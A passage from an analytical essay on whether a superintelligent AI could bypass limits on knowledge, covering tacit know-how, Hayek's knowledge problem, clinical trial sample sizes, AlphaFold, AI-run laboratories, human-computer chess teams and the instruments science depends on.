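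A machine could avoid much of this burden, because a company can train a model once and copy it, and the same model can learn every field. Some early evidence suggests that this breadth helps. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb cites a 2025 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which individuals with AI matched the performance of teams without it. However, the task was to come up with ideas for consumer products, which is very different from research at the frontier of a deep science.

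Broad knowledge also isn't enough. Language models had been trained on much of the scientific literature by 2023, but their big results in mathematics came only in 2026, after they had become much better at reasoning. People may also have more to learn as machines add new results. According to Noah Smith, even Terence Tao used AI to help him understand the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture.

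### Know-how that people cannot write down

Some knowledge is never written down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966, "We can know more than we can tell." People can recognise a friend's face, for example, but can't say how. Economists and philosophers call such know-how *tacit knowledge*. *F.A. Hayek on the Discovery, Use and Transmission of Knowledge* (Howes, 2020) gives the example of technicians who read X-rays. They see objects where a layperson sees random shapes, and they probably do so without consciously considering the clues.

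Machines have also learned to recognise faces and read X-rays without anyone putting the skill into words. They learned from large numbers of images labelled with the right answers. So knowledge that people can't state may still be easy to show by example, if somebody records the examples.

Noah Smith thinks this could work for whole factories. His example is Zeiss, the German company that makes the mirrors for the machines that print the most advanced computer chips. If one of these mirrors were the size of Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. According to Smith, nobody knows how Zeiss does this, not even at Zeiss, because the method consists of countless small tricks and each employee knows different ones. He reasons that if anyone could write the method down or explain it, China would have stolen or bought it by now. But a rival with a complete description would still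 need the polishing and measuring equipment, and suppliers good enough to build that equipment, so the failure to copy Zeiss doesn't prove that the method can't be written down.

Smith suggests that a company could give its workers smart glasses and gloves, fill its plant with sensors, and have an AI use the recordings to propose small improvements. These devices could record where workers look, how they move, the order of their steps, the temperature and vibration of the machines, and the quality of the output. The recordings would miss some of what workers notice but don't act on. They would also contain few examples of rare faults, which may be the cases where an experienced worker is most valuable.

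Working out which habits matter is harder. If the best polisher always gets the best glass, a recording can't separate the effect of her skill from that of the glass. If everyone in the plant warms a tool before using it, the data can't show what would happen if they stopped. Someone has to vary the habits deliberately and see what changes.

How many trials this takes depends on how the habits interact. Thirty habits, each either followed or not, allow $2^{30}$ combinations, or about a billion. If each habit has its own separate effect, there are 31 numbers to estimate (one per habit and a baseline), and a well-designed experiment could estimate them in a few dozen trials. If every pair of habits also interacts, there are 466 numbers to estimate. At one trial a week, 31 trials take about seven months and 466 take about nine years, unless the plant can run them in parallel. A smarter analyst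 could choose the trials better and guess which interactions to ignore, but would still have to wait for each trial to produce its glass.

Smith's own application also involves less recording of tacit knowledge than it seems to. He wants American companies to catch up with China at refining rare earths, a group of metals that are hard to separate. But the people who know the tricks work in Chinese plants, and recording American workers can't capture what they don't know. The recordings would mainly help companies run experiments faster, which could be very valuable but is different from extracting knowledge that somebody already has.

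The best evidence that software can extract such knowledge comes from office work. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied about 5,000 customer-support agents, some of whom got an AI assistant that had learned from past conversations. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems per hour on average. Novices gained much more and the most experienced agents gained little, as one would expect if the assistant was passing on what good agents already did. But a transcript records nearly everything a support agent does, while a recording of someone polishing a mirror captures much less of the work.

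Smith cites no plant that has tried his scheme. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, are optimistic that AI can turn tacit knowledge into something companies can store and copy. They grant that people are better at folding laundry, reading faces and handling rare cases, but expect that advantage to shrink.

### Hayek's problem

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek described knowledge that may be easy to state but is hard to collect. A shipper knows that a steamer is about to leave half empty, and an estate agent knows about an opportunity that will be gone tomorrow. A central planner can't collect all these facts in time, and turning them into statistics removes the details that matter. Hayek thought that prices solve much of the problem. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people use less of it, without needing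 to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for it.

Faster machines would solve this problem if it were one of computation. Hayek wrote that if we had all the relevant information, the remaining problem would be "purely one of logic." In 1967 the Polish economist Oskar Lange proposed putting the economy's equations on a computer, which he said would solve them in less than a second. He called the market a computing device from before the electronic age. He admitted that some economic processes might be too complex for any computer, but his claim about speed no longer sounds absurd. Solving $n$ linear equations takes roughly $\tfrac{2}{3}n^3$ operations. For a million equations that is about $7\times10^{17}$, and the fastest supercomputers do more than $10^{18}$ per second. Real economies aren't linear, so this is only a rough guide.

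The computer still needs the numbers for the equations. Many of them exist before anyone asks for them, and machines are already good at collecting those. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that a shopkeeper used to know more than a distant executive about surplus stock or which customer always buys peppermint ice cream. Walmart's headquarters can now learn such things from its sales data. Goldfarb replies that knowledge can also flow the other way, since a café owner with AI could do the forecasting and stock planning that only a chain's head office can do now. Either way, this part of Hayek's problem is getting easier.

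Other numbers don't exist until people make choices. Hayek (2002), in *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, a translation of a 1968 lecture, argues that competition reveals facts that would otherwise remain unknown, including which things are worth making. Lange, although he was defending planning, gives a good example when he notes that the television industry created the demand for television sets. In 1920 no survey could have measured how much people would pay for one. The economist Daron Acemoglu, in *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?* (reprinted in Addis Fortune, 2026), also reads Hayek as concerned with how information is created as much as how it is used. On that reading, he writes, even an all-powerful language model could not handle the problem.

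That conclusion seems too strong. A machine could predict many of people's choices from their earlier ones, and could probably guess better than today's companies which new products people will like. When it was unsure, it could offer a product to a few people and see who bought it. But then it would be using Hayek's discovery procedure, only faster and with fewer failures.

People also have reasons to hide what they know. A seller who would accept £100 doesn't want to tell that to a buyer who might pay £150. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and seller each keep their valuation private, and it is uncertain whether a deal would benefit both, no set of rules can guarantee every worthwhile deal unless someone else puts in money or one side has to trade against its will. More computing power doesn't get around this theorem. A superintelligence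 would have to learn the valuations in some other way, perhaps from the two sides' past behaviour, and people who knew it was watching would have a reason to behave differently.

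## Knowledge that nobody has: data, experiments and time

A buyer and a seller each know at least their own valuation, but nobody knows whether an untested drug will keep patients alive. Reading everything people have written won't reveal it, so somebody has to give the drug to patients and wait.

### Why thinking cannot replace measurement

Information theory makes this precise. The *mutual information* $I(X;Y)$ between a fact $X$ and some data $Y$ is the number of bits by which seeing the data reduces uncertainty about the fact, on average. Suppose someone computes a result $Z$ from the data, by any method at all, and has no other access to $X$. The *data-processing inequality* is then

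$$I(X;Z)\le I(X;Y).$$

An analysis $Z$ of data $Y$ never holds more information about the world $X$ than the data did. Because $Z$ adds only calculation, $Y$ and $Z$ together hold exactly as much information about $X$ as $Y$ does alone, and $Z$ by itself can't hold more than the two together.

For example, suppose that half of the people who come to a clinic have a disease, and that a test for it is right 90% of the time. Settling whether a patient has the disease takes one bit of information, and the test result supplies 0.53 bits. Thinking more about that result cannot raise the figure. A second, equally accurate test whose errors are independent of the first raises the total to 0.74 bits.

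The inequality limits what anyone can get out of data, but people may be far below that limit. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses AlphaZero, a game-playing program that reached superhuman strength from the rules of its games and practice against itself. In the standard theory, it learned almost nothing, because the rules already determine which moves are good. Finzi and colleagues object that no real mind can work out all the consequences of the rules. They define *epiplexity* as the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data, and argue that computation can increase it.

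This helps explain why AI could advance so quickly in mathematics without new measurements. The axioms already determined whether the Jacobian conjecture was true, and someone only had to find the counterexample. But nobody can work out whether an untested drug works from what has already been written down.

### How many patients a trial needs

Suppose that 10% of patients with some disease die within five years, and that a new drug would cut this to 8%. To find out, doctors give the drug to a random half of the volunteers and compare deaths in the two halves, or *arms*. Luck alone will make the numbers differ somewhat. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference when the drug does nothing, and want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which they call 80% *power*. The number of patients they need in each arm is about

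$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.10\times0.90+0.08\times0.92)}{(0.10-0.08)^2}\approx 3{,}200.$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With 3,200 patients in each arm, doctors can expect about 320 deaths without the drug and 256 with it. With only 500 in each arm, they would expect 50 and 40. Chance alone often produces a gap of 10 deaths, so the trial would detect the effect only about one time in five.

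A superintelligent statistician could gain a little by adjusting for each patient's age and health. But it would still need thousands of patients, because the evidence comes from counting how many of them die.

It could do much better by changing the trial. The table shows roughly how many patients some alternatives would need in total for the same error risk and power.

| Change to the trial | Patients in all |
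|---|---|
| None | 6,400 |
| The drug helps only 40% of patients, halving their death rate, and doctors enrol only those | 860, after screening about 2,200 |
| Past records establish that 10% die without the drug, so everyone gets it | 1,700 |
| Doctors measure a substance in the blood, which the drug shifts by half a standard deviation, instead of counting deaths | 130 |
| Doctors check the results halfway and stop if the benefit is already clear | 5,800 on average |

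These savings are large, but most of them depend on earlier measurements. To enrol the right 40%, doctors must know what distinguishes them. Past records help only if today's patients resemble past ones. A blood measurement is useful only if it predicts survival, which researchers can learn only by following patients until some of them die. In 1989 a large trial found that drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack made patients more likely to die, although doctors had taken the suppression as a good sign.

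Early stopping doesn't require such knowledge, but it saves the least here. Under a common rule that requires very strong evidence to stop at the halfway point, the trial would have about a one in five chance of stopping then. If the drug cut deaths to 5% instead of 8%, the trial would almost certainly stop then.

### Three frames of a falling apple

The best-known argument that a superintelligence could go extremely far with very little data is a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. He imagines an Earth where the average IQ is 140. Stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit per second, and after a month and a half the roughly four million bits form a picture. Another picture arrives every ten years. The pictures show a world with more dimensions than ours, and scientists work out enough of its physics to predict the fifth picture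 almost exactly.

The argument behind the story goes roughly as follows:

1. The basic laws of physics are fairly simple, and mathematicians often invent the tools for them early. Riemann had described curved geometries before Einstein needed them.
2. People use evidence very inefficiently. A civilisation full of Einsteins, with ten years to study each frame of a video, would learn far more from it than a person who glances at a falling apple.
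3. The theoretical limit is higher still. One bit of data can, on average, eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. An ideal reasoner would apply each bit to every hypothesis that a computer could express, giving simpler ones more weight at the start, a procedure called *Solomonoff induction*.
4. A superintelligence could do ten years' worth of thinking between one frame and the next.

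Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame, though it might rank Newton's theory higher.

The second and third premises seem right. Twenty bits are enough to pick one hypothesis out of a million, and a single frame holds far more than that. But as Yudkowsky himself says, a bit uncorrelated with a quantity carries no information about it, so the dispute is about how much a falling apple reveals about gravity. The story can't settle that, because its author decided that the scientists would succeed.

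A computational physicist who blogs as titotal argues that a video of a falling apple would reveal very little. It would show the apple accelerating downwards, but many theories predict that. The ground might push or pull on everything equally, the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or objects might simply speed up when nothing stops them. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object about $10^{25}$ times as massive as anything in the picture, so a reasoner that prefers simple theories would have no reason to favour it. Even if it guessed that masses attract each other, it couldn't tell whether the force falls with the square or the cube of the distance.

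Two apples in the same video would fall side by side without visibly moving towards each other, which would even seem to count against Newton. If they weigh 100 grams each and hang half a metre apart, gravity moves each of them by about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal gives a figure ten times smaller, apparently because of an arithmetic slip, but no webcam could detect either.) A gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. When Henry Cavendish measured this attraction in 1798, he needed heavy lead balls, a very sensitive balance and a case to keep out draughts. Astronomers chose between Newton's theory and Einstein's using tiny deviations in Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight near the Sun during an eclipse.

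More frames also wouldn't help much, because the two-thousandth shows almost nothing that the first twenty didn't. titotal illustrates the point with computer-generated pictures of an apple and some grass, where the relevant code contains no gravity of either kind.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Yudkowsky claims only that the machine would *consider* general relativity. A mind that could list every simple theory would include it. But engineers can't use a theory until they know it is the right one, and to find that out the machine would need Cavendish's balance or the astronomers' telescopes. It could probably design better instruments and get by with fewer observations. As titotal grants, a real AI would also start with much more than a few frames. It could read the results of every published experiment.

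### Facts that follow from no law

The argument about the apple concerns the laws of physics, which are unusually easy to learn from little data because they are the same everywhere. Most of what people want to know is more specific. The main equations of physics fit on a page, but a human genome has about three billion letters, and two people's genomes differ at millions of places. The laws of physics don't determine which letters a particular patient has, because that depends on her ancestors and the mutations they happened to pass on. Even a mind that knew all of physics could only guess her genome without seeing her DNA, which a sequencing machine can read in a day or so.

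*The Structure of Opacity* (2025) calls such questions data-limited, because nobody took the measurement, the evidence has been destroyed, or many different histories would have left the same traces. The essay places part of medicine close to this category. Of roughly 11,000 known human diseases, only about 600 have an approved treatment. The essay attributes much of this gap to ordinary unfinished science, but a drug's effect depends on feedback throughout the body, so running a trial is often the most efficient way to learn it.

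That seems right about today's drugs. It may be less true of future ones, because researchers can sometimes find a shortcut that replaces thousands of measurements, as they already have for protein shapes.

### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape largely determined by the chain. Biologists could read the chains easily but had to measure the shapes one at a time, and each often took months or years. In principle they already had the information needed to work out the shapes, but they lacked a practical way to compute them.

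In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 supplied a way to predict a protein's folded shape from its amino acid sequence. It learned from about 170,000 measured structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971 with seven. The archive's managers have estimated that redoing an average structure would cost about $100,000, so replacing all of them would cost around $17 billion. AlphaFold also uses the sequences of related proteins from other species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often goes with a change in the other, so positions that change together are probably close together. AlphaFold becomes much less accurate when it has fewer than about 30 related sequences to compare.

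Better reasoning mattered a lot too. Every two years researchers hold a contest in which entrants predict protein shapes that experimenters have measured but not yet published. DeepMind had the best entry in both 2018 and 2020, and its typical score on the hardest proteins rose from just under 60 out of 100 to 87, while the archive grew by only about a fifth. So by 2018 the binding limit seems to have been the method rather than the data. AlphaFold also improved by learning from its own predictions for about 350,000 chains whose shapes nobody had measured, much as Finzi and colleagues would expect.

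In 1971, with seven structures to work from, a superintelligence might have simulated the physics of protein folding instead. In 2011 researchers at D. E. Shaw Research simulated the folding of 12 small proteins on a computer they had built for the purpose. But most proteins are larger and fold more slowly, and no machine in 1971 came close to the necessary speed. Even a correct method would have had to be checked against some measured shapes. AlphaFold therefore supports both sides, since the data contained much more than biologists had extracted, but collecting it took them half a century.

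Knowing a protein's shape is only an early step towards a drug. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) lists some of the later steps for a cancer drug. Researchers have to learn how cells modify the protein after it forms, find a compound that disrupts it without doing too much other harm, and test that compound in cells, animals and people.

### Laboratories that run themselves

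Mathematicians can often check a candidate answer as soon as a machine produces it, at almost no cost. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer (Zitnik, 2026, *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*). Several groups are therefore connecting AI models to robots that run the experiments.

The best-documented case so far is a project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how the language model GPT-5 looked for a cheaper way to make proteins outside living cells, by mixing the contents of burst bacteria with DNA and dozens of other ingredients. GPT-5 chose the mixtures, and robots made four copies of each in small wells. The robots measured how much of a glowing test protein each mixture produced, and GPT-5 used the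 results to plan the next round.

In six rounds over six months, the laboratory tested 29,527 different mixtures. The best one made the protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the $698 per gram of the best earlier recipe. Only two of the 480 plates that GPT-5 designed had fundamental flaws.

Those numbers understate how much of the work people did. They chose the problem and set the rules for the experiments, according to Buntz's *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (2026). The biggest improvement came in the round when they gave GPT-5 internet access, tools for analysing data and the paper describing the earlier record. They had also improved the DNA and the bacterial extract by then, so nobody can say how much each change contributed. Michael Jewett, who led the team behind the earlier record, called the new recipe "broadly similar" to his own, but GPT-5 had suggested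 one of his main savings before it saw his paper. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the result covers a single protein. When the researchers tried one of the new mixtures on twelve other proteins, it produced six of them in amounts large enough to see by a standard method.

Each batch generally had to sit at 30°C for about 20 hours. Six rounds of that add up to only five days, a small part of the six months. More robots and better preparation could have made the project much faster before the 20 hours became the limit. The team's choice of a method with little waiting also helped. The bacteria still had to grow, but workers could grow them in advance and freeze the extract.

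In other laboratories, too, planning has become much faster than testing. *ШІ наближає "інопланетну науку"*, from the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Україна, relays an account by the chemistry company Molecule.one, which used Google's Gemini 4 Argon to look for a new reaction in October 2026. The system planned 384 experiments in half an hour. Most of them failed because two of the starting materials were incompatible, and neither the AI nor the chemists had noticed. A later series gave the desired product in 37 of 96 attempts, and the whole project took about a month. Faster planning would have saved almost no time, but a planner that had foreseen the incompatibility might have avoided a whole round of experiments.

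A system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden produced 1,933 hypotheses about yeast from some 60,000 recorded facts and new measurements. *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn*, in The Brighter Side of News, reports that the researchers then tested hypotheses involving only five of the 16 amino acids covered. They found several new effects, including that a substance called aminoadipate partly protected yeast from formic acid.

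Better language models won't remove this bottleneck by themselves. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that automated laboratories existed before they used language models, and still depend on robots, instruments and carefully designed procedures. Ginkgo's co-founder Reshma Shetty told Buntz that she doesn't expect laboratory experiments ever to become unnecessary. Her company sells such experiments, so she has an interest in saying this, but nothing in these projects suggests she is wrong.

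### Waiting for the world

Once robots and planning are fast enough, the limit is how long the process itself takes, which varies enormously. Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف* describes PoLARIS, an American laboratory that makes light-emitting materials in tiny flowing droplets. It ran 120 experiments in 12 hours and used each result to choose the next recipe. The table shows how many rounds fit into ten years when each has to wait for the one before it.

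| Experiment | Time per round | Rounds in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Light-emitting materials in droplets | 6 minutes | About 880,000 |
| Proteins made outside cells | 20 hours | About 4,400 |
| Lifespan of mice | 2 to 3 years | 3 to 5 |
| Five-year survival of patients | 5 years | 2 |

Choosing each experiment well matters much more when only a few rounds are possible. A superintelligence could also run many experiments at once, as long as they don't depend on each other's results. For example, with enough funding, it could test nine hundred drugs simultaneously on nine hundred groups of mice.

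More patients can sometimes make up for less time. Doctors could stop the trial described earlier after one year instead of five, but far fewer patients would have died by then. If the risk of death and the drug's benefit were steady over the five years, the doctors would need about 15,500 patients in each arm instead of 3,200. They would still miss any side effect that first appears in the third year.

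Ageing is harder still to study, because directly testing whether a drug lengthens human life would take decades. Researchers hope to use signs of ageing in the blood instead, but they first have to show that slowing those signs makes people live longer. In some studies, researchers froze blood samples decades ago and recorded when the donors died. New instruments can measure substances in those samples that nobody could measure then, so researchers can find out which of them predicted an early death without waiting decades more. To learn whether a drug that changes those substances also delays death, they would still have to give it to people and wait.

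## Technology: whether human power comes from brains or from tools

Researchers can learn new things from decades-old blood samples because instruments have improved since then. Better tools also explain much of what people can do now but could not do a thousand years ago. Some people therefore argue that human power comes from tools rather than brains, and that a machine with a better brain would change less than its makers expect.

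### The argument from tools

The best-known argument that human power comes from tools is in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They focus on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They argue that human biology has changed little since prehistoric times while human power has grown enormously, so the growth must have come from knowledge and technology. In their view, AI is one more technology that people can use. They conclude that we should compare AI with people who have AI, and they see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than those people.

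They are right about the history, but it can't show that brains matter little, because intelligence $I$ stayed nearly constant while tools and knowledge $R$ grew. In the earlier notation, where $q(I,R)$ is the quality of a result, we can learn a lot from history about $\partial q/\partial R$ but almost nothing about $\partial q/\partial I$. To measure the effect of intelligence, we would have to give the same tools to minds of different ability. The nearest comparison we have is with other species. Chimpanzees, whose brains are about a third the size of ours, have had sticks and stones for as long as our ancestors did, and they use them to crack nuts and fish for termites.

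*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, asks where technology came from, if not from intelligence. Even if Henrich is right that much of it came from copying and small improvements, somebody had to think of each improvement. A machine that thought of improvements faster could also develop tools faster, at least where progress is limited by a lack of ideas.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander's reply for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, also disputes the claim that AI is one more technology. Alexander predicts that AI will begin to improve itself within about ten years, and that the result will overturn Narayanan and Kapoor's judgements about what it can't do. They replied in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system, so it can't overcome them by improving its own design. That seems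 right about clinical trials, for example. But a trial takes just as long for people with AI as for AI alone, so their reply doesn't help to decide whether AI is one more technology.

### Whether the person still adds something

Someone who copies every move from a chess program could beat the world champion, but so could anyone else with the same program. *AI is not normal technology* objects that people with AI outperform AI alone only by definition, because every improvement in the machine also counts as an improvement in the pair. Alexander mocks the same reasoning in his reply, citing a half-serious 2017 paper which argues that no machine could ever be larger than a human, because a person standing on a train is in some sense larger than the train.

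A fairer test is to take the person away and see whether the result gets worse:

$$\text{person's contribution}=q(\text{person with AI})-q(\text{AI alone}).$$

In a 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan describes roughly this question as a race between people with AI and AI systems that act alone. He thinks people can win it for the foreseeable future, though he allows that this may become impossible in the distant future. His case rests partly on policy, since he wants to prevent AI from owning and running companies. Such rules could keep people in charge, but they wouldn't be evidence that people were making better decisions.

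### Teams of people and computers in chess

Chess players have tested this since the 1990s. In 1998, the year after he lost to IBM's Deep Blue computer, Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match in which both could consult computers. It ended 3–3, according to History of Information's *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event*. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers. He thought the computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

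In later "freestyle" tournaments, a team could combine any number of people and programs. Ozymandias (2019), writing on a forum for freestyle players, counts eight major events between May 2005 and April 2008, with $132,000 in prizes. A team called ZackS won the first (Chess for All Ages, *Chess of the Future -or- Chess of the Past?*, 2010). Its two amateurs, using three ordinary computers, finished ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. According to the blog post *Centaurs of vibe coding*, Kasparov concluded that the amateurs were better at coaching their machines, by deciding what each should examine and then combining the answers.

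According to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), the human's job was usually only to choose which program to trust when the programs disagreed. That was useful while every program had weaknesses that an attentive person could learn.

It is hard to say exactly when chess programs stopped benefiting from human help. In February 2010, *AI in Chess/Kasparov*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, noted that the amount a human could contribute "keeps shrinking." *AI is not normal technology* says people stopped being useful around 2013. But History of Information names Intagrand, a team of people and programs, as the best freestyle chess player of 2014. The writer Kevin Kelly reported that in a large tournament that year, teams won 53 games and programs on their own won 42. Entrants chose whether to play as a team, so teams may have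 won more because the best-prepared entrants preferred to play that way. By 2024, according to Marginal Revolution, a program was choosing between the engines.

Teams of humans and computers therefore had a clear advantage for perhaps 10 to 15 years. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that programs took about 49 years to go from human beginner level to surpassing the best humans. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines, nearly all top games now end in draws, so whatever people may still add rarely wins a game.

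As a machine improves, a person has less to add by correcting it. Suppose that a person answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time and a machine 90% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. On average, they would disagree on 26 of every 100 questions, and the person would be right on 8 of those. Overruling the machine in only those 8 cases would raise the team's score to 98%. If the machine's accuracy rose to 99%, the person would be right in fewer than one in 25 disagreements, and even perfect overruling would add only 0.8 percentage points, which a few mistaken overrulings would more than cancel out.

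Narayanan and Kapoor accept that in chess "the human can hardly do better than simply deferring to AI." They attribute this to human slowness, which they consider irrelevant to most real tasks, and they expect AI to surpass people in few other areas. Forecasting and persuasion are their main examples of areas where they expect people to keep up. *AI is not normal technology* replies that machines have also overtaken people at predicting protein shapes and proving theorems, which were not matters of speed. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that they were, since, as Deutsch argues, a person with enough time could do any calculation that a computer does. But in that case slowness limits people in a great many tasks.

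Chess may not be a good guide to other activities. In *Gwern about centaurs*, avturchin (2018) relayed the writer Gwern Branwen's prediction that no useful combination of person and machine would last more than ten years. A commenter objected that chess, unlike most of life, has a limited set of moves and gives the players full information. Gwern answered that, in that case, Kasparov and the economist Tyler Cowen shouldn't have drawn general lessons from chess while human-machine teams were winning. That is a fair reply to Kasparov and Cowen, but it doesn't answer the commenter's objection.

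### Teams outside chess

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them helped when people were better than the AI, but made the results worse when the AI was better. Combinations did relatively well at creating things such as text or images, though few of the experiments tested this.

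*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) asked 50 doctors to diagnose written cases. Doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 typically scored 76%, while those with only their usual resources scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. In a later trial of treatment decisions, doctors with GPT-4 did better than doctors without it, and about as well as GPT-4 alone. These experiments all used models from 2023 or earlier, so doctors probably have less to add to newer models on the same tasks.

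But the AI in the diagnosis study had some human help. Somebody had examined each patient and decided what to write down, and the researchers had written GPT-4's instructions carefully. People can contribute a lot when they know something that the machine doesn't. Narayanan makes a related point about software. Somebody has to find out what the customer needs before anyone writes code, and somebody has to take responsibility for the result afterwards. He estimates that coding was only about a third of the work. Even instant coding would therefore leave about two thirds of the job, unless machines also learn to ask customers what they need.

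AI agents may be getting closer to doing whole jobs. In *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examine Google's claim that a few dozen agents built an operating system from a single prompt. They point out that the prompt ran to many thousands of lines, and that Google released neither the prompt nor the code. Still, they accept the project as further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help. People seem to have contributed mainly before the agents started.

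Speed could also push people out of decisions they would have improved. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that a person who has to approve every action of an AI system usually either approves actions without really checking them or loses to a less careful competitor. They would rather have people set limits, monitor and audit, much as operators run a nuclear reactor while automatic tools handle the fast parts. This works for a reactor because engineers can specify in advance what the fast parts should do. It is harder to see how it would work against an opponent who keeps changing tactics, and Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis.

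### Questions that waited for an instrument

Missing tools can stop people and machines alike. Aristarchus proposed in the third century BC that the Earth goes round the Sun, but astronomers had no observation that could settle the question for more than 1,800 years. In 1610 Galileo saw through a telescope that Venus has a full set of phases, as the Moon does. In Ptolemy's Earth-centred system, Venus is always nearer to us than the Sun is, so it could never look almost full. The naked eye can't see these phases because it can't make out details smaller than about 60 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), and a full Venus is only about 10 arcseconds across.

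Galileo's observation was also consistent with Tycho Brahe's compromise, in which the planets circle the Sun and the Sun circles the Earth. If the Earth moves, however, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly over the year. Friedrich Bessel measured such a shift in 1838, of about 0.3 arcseconds, which is 200 times too small for the naked eye. By then almost all astronomers had concluded from Newton's physics that the Earth moved, without needing this measurement. But Bessel's measurement also gave the distance to the star, about ten light-years, which nobody could have deduced from Newton's physics.

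DNA sequencing settled a decades-long dispute over whether our ancestors had children with Neanderthals. Experts hadn't been able to agree on what the skeletons showed. In 2010 Svante Pääbo's team published a draft of the Neanderthal genome, pieced together from bones roughly 40,000 years old. The genome was closer to those of Europeans and Asians than to those of Africans. The team estimated that 1 to 4% of the DNA of people outside Africa came from Neanderthals.

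Research depends on what tools cost as well as on whether they exist. The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimates that sequencing a human genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and less than $1,000 twenty years later. To link rare mutations to diseases, researchers must compare hundreds of thousands of people, which they could do only at the lower price.

A computer is an instrument that makes longer calculations practical but adds no observations. During the First World War, Lewis Fry Richardson spent weeks working out a six-hour weather forecast by hand, and the result was badly wrong. He guessed that it would take 64,000 people calculating to keep up with the weather. In 1950 a team with ENIAC, an early American computer, used simpler equations to make 24-hour forecasts in about 24 hours each. A superintelligence would have this tool from the start, but it would still need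 telescopes and sequencing machines to make observations.

### Designing a tool and building it

A superintelligence could get some new tools almost as soon as it had thought of them, such as programs and anything that existing equipment can make from a description. Companies already make DNA to order, so a newly designed protein can be produced within weeks. The telescope was nearly as easy to make in 1609. Galileo heard about the invention and soon made his own, because craftsmen had been grinding lenses for spectacles for about three centuries. Aristarchus, in the third century BC, would have had to work out how to make suitable glass first.

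The machines that print the most advanced computer chips are at the other extreme. In each machine, a laser hits some 50,000 droplets of molten tin per second to produce a kind of ultraviolet light. Air and glass absorb this light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off the Zeiss mirrors. Researchers in Japan first formed images with such light in the mid-1980s, but phones with chips printed this way went on sale only in 2019. The Dutch company ASML, which builds the machines, relies on thousands of suppliers. For years the light was too weak for factories, and engineers had to build and run one light source after another to find out what went wrong.

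Suppose a tool requires ten generations of equipment, each used to make the next, and each generation takes a year to design and a year to build. Instant design would cut the wait from twenty years to ten. A superintelligence would have to build faster or skip some generations to shorten the wait further.

Skipping is sometimes possible. To make a very flat metal plate, it might seem that you need an even flatter one to compare it with. Nineteenth-century engineers such as Joseph Whitworth avoided this by making three plates together and scraping them until every pair fitted. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be how far each plate bulges, with negative numbers for hollows. Two plates fit when the bulge of one fills the hollow of the other, so

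$$a=-b,\quad b=-c,\quad c=-a \quad\Rightarrow\quad a=b=c=0.$$

A clever idea replaced a whole chain of flatter and flatter plates, although somebody still had to scrape the metal.

Sometimes a tool doesn't get built even when workshops are capable of making it. Charles Babbage designed a mechanical calculator, Difference Engine No. 2, in the 1840s. London's Science Museum built its calculating section in 1991, to a precision that Victorian workshops could have reached, and it worked. The British government had already spent about £17,000 on an earlier engine that Babbage never finished, and it wouldn't pay for another. Babbage was probably limited more by money than by brains or machine tools.

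Even a proven tool takes time to make in large numbers. If robots took one year to build a copy of themselves and everything they depend on, from mines to chip factories, they would need about ten years to multiply a thousandfold. Nobody knows how much a superintelligence could shorten that year. Some bacteria copy themselves from simple nutrients in 20 minutes, so it is physically possible to copy much faster, at least for machines that small.

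## Unpredictable systems: noise and chaos

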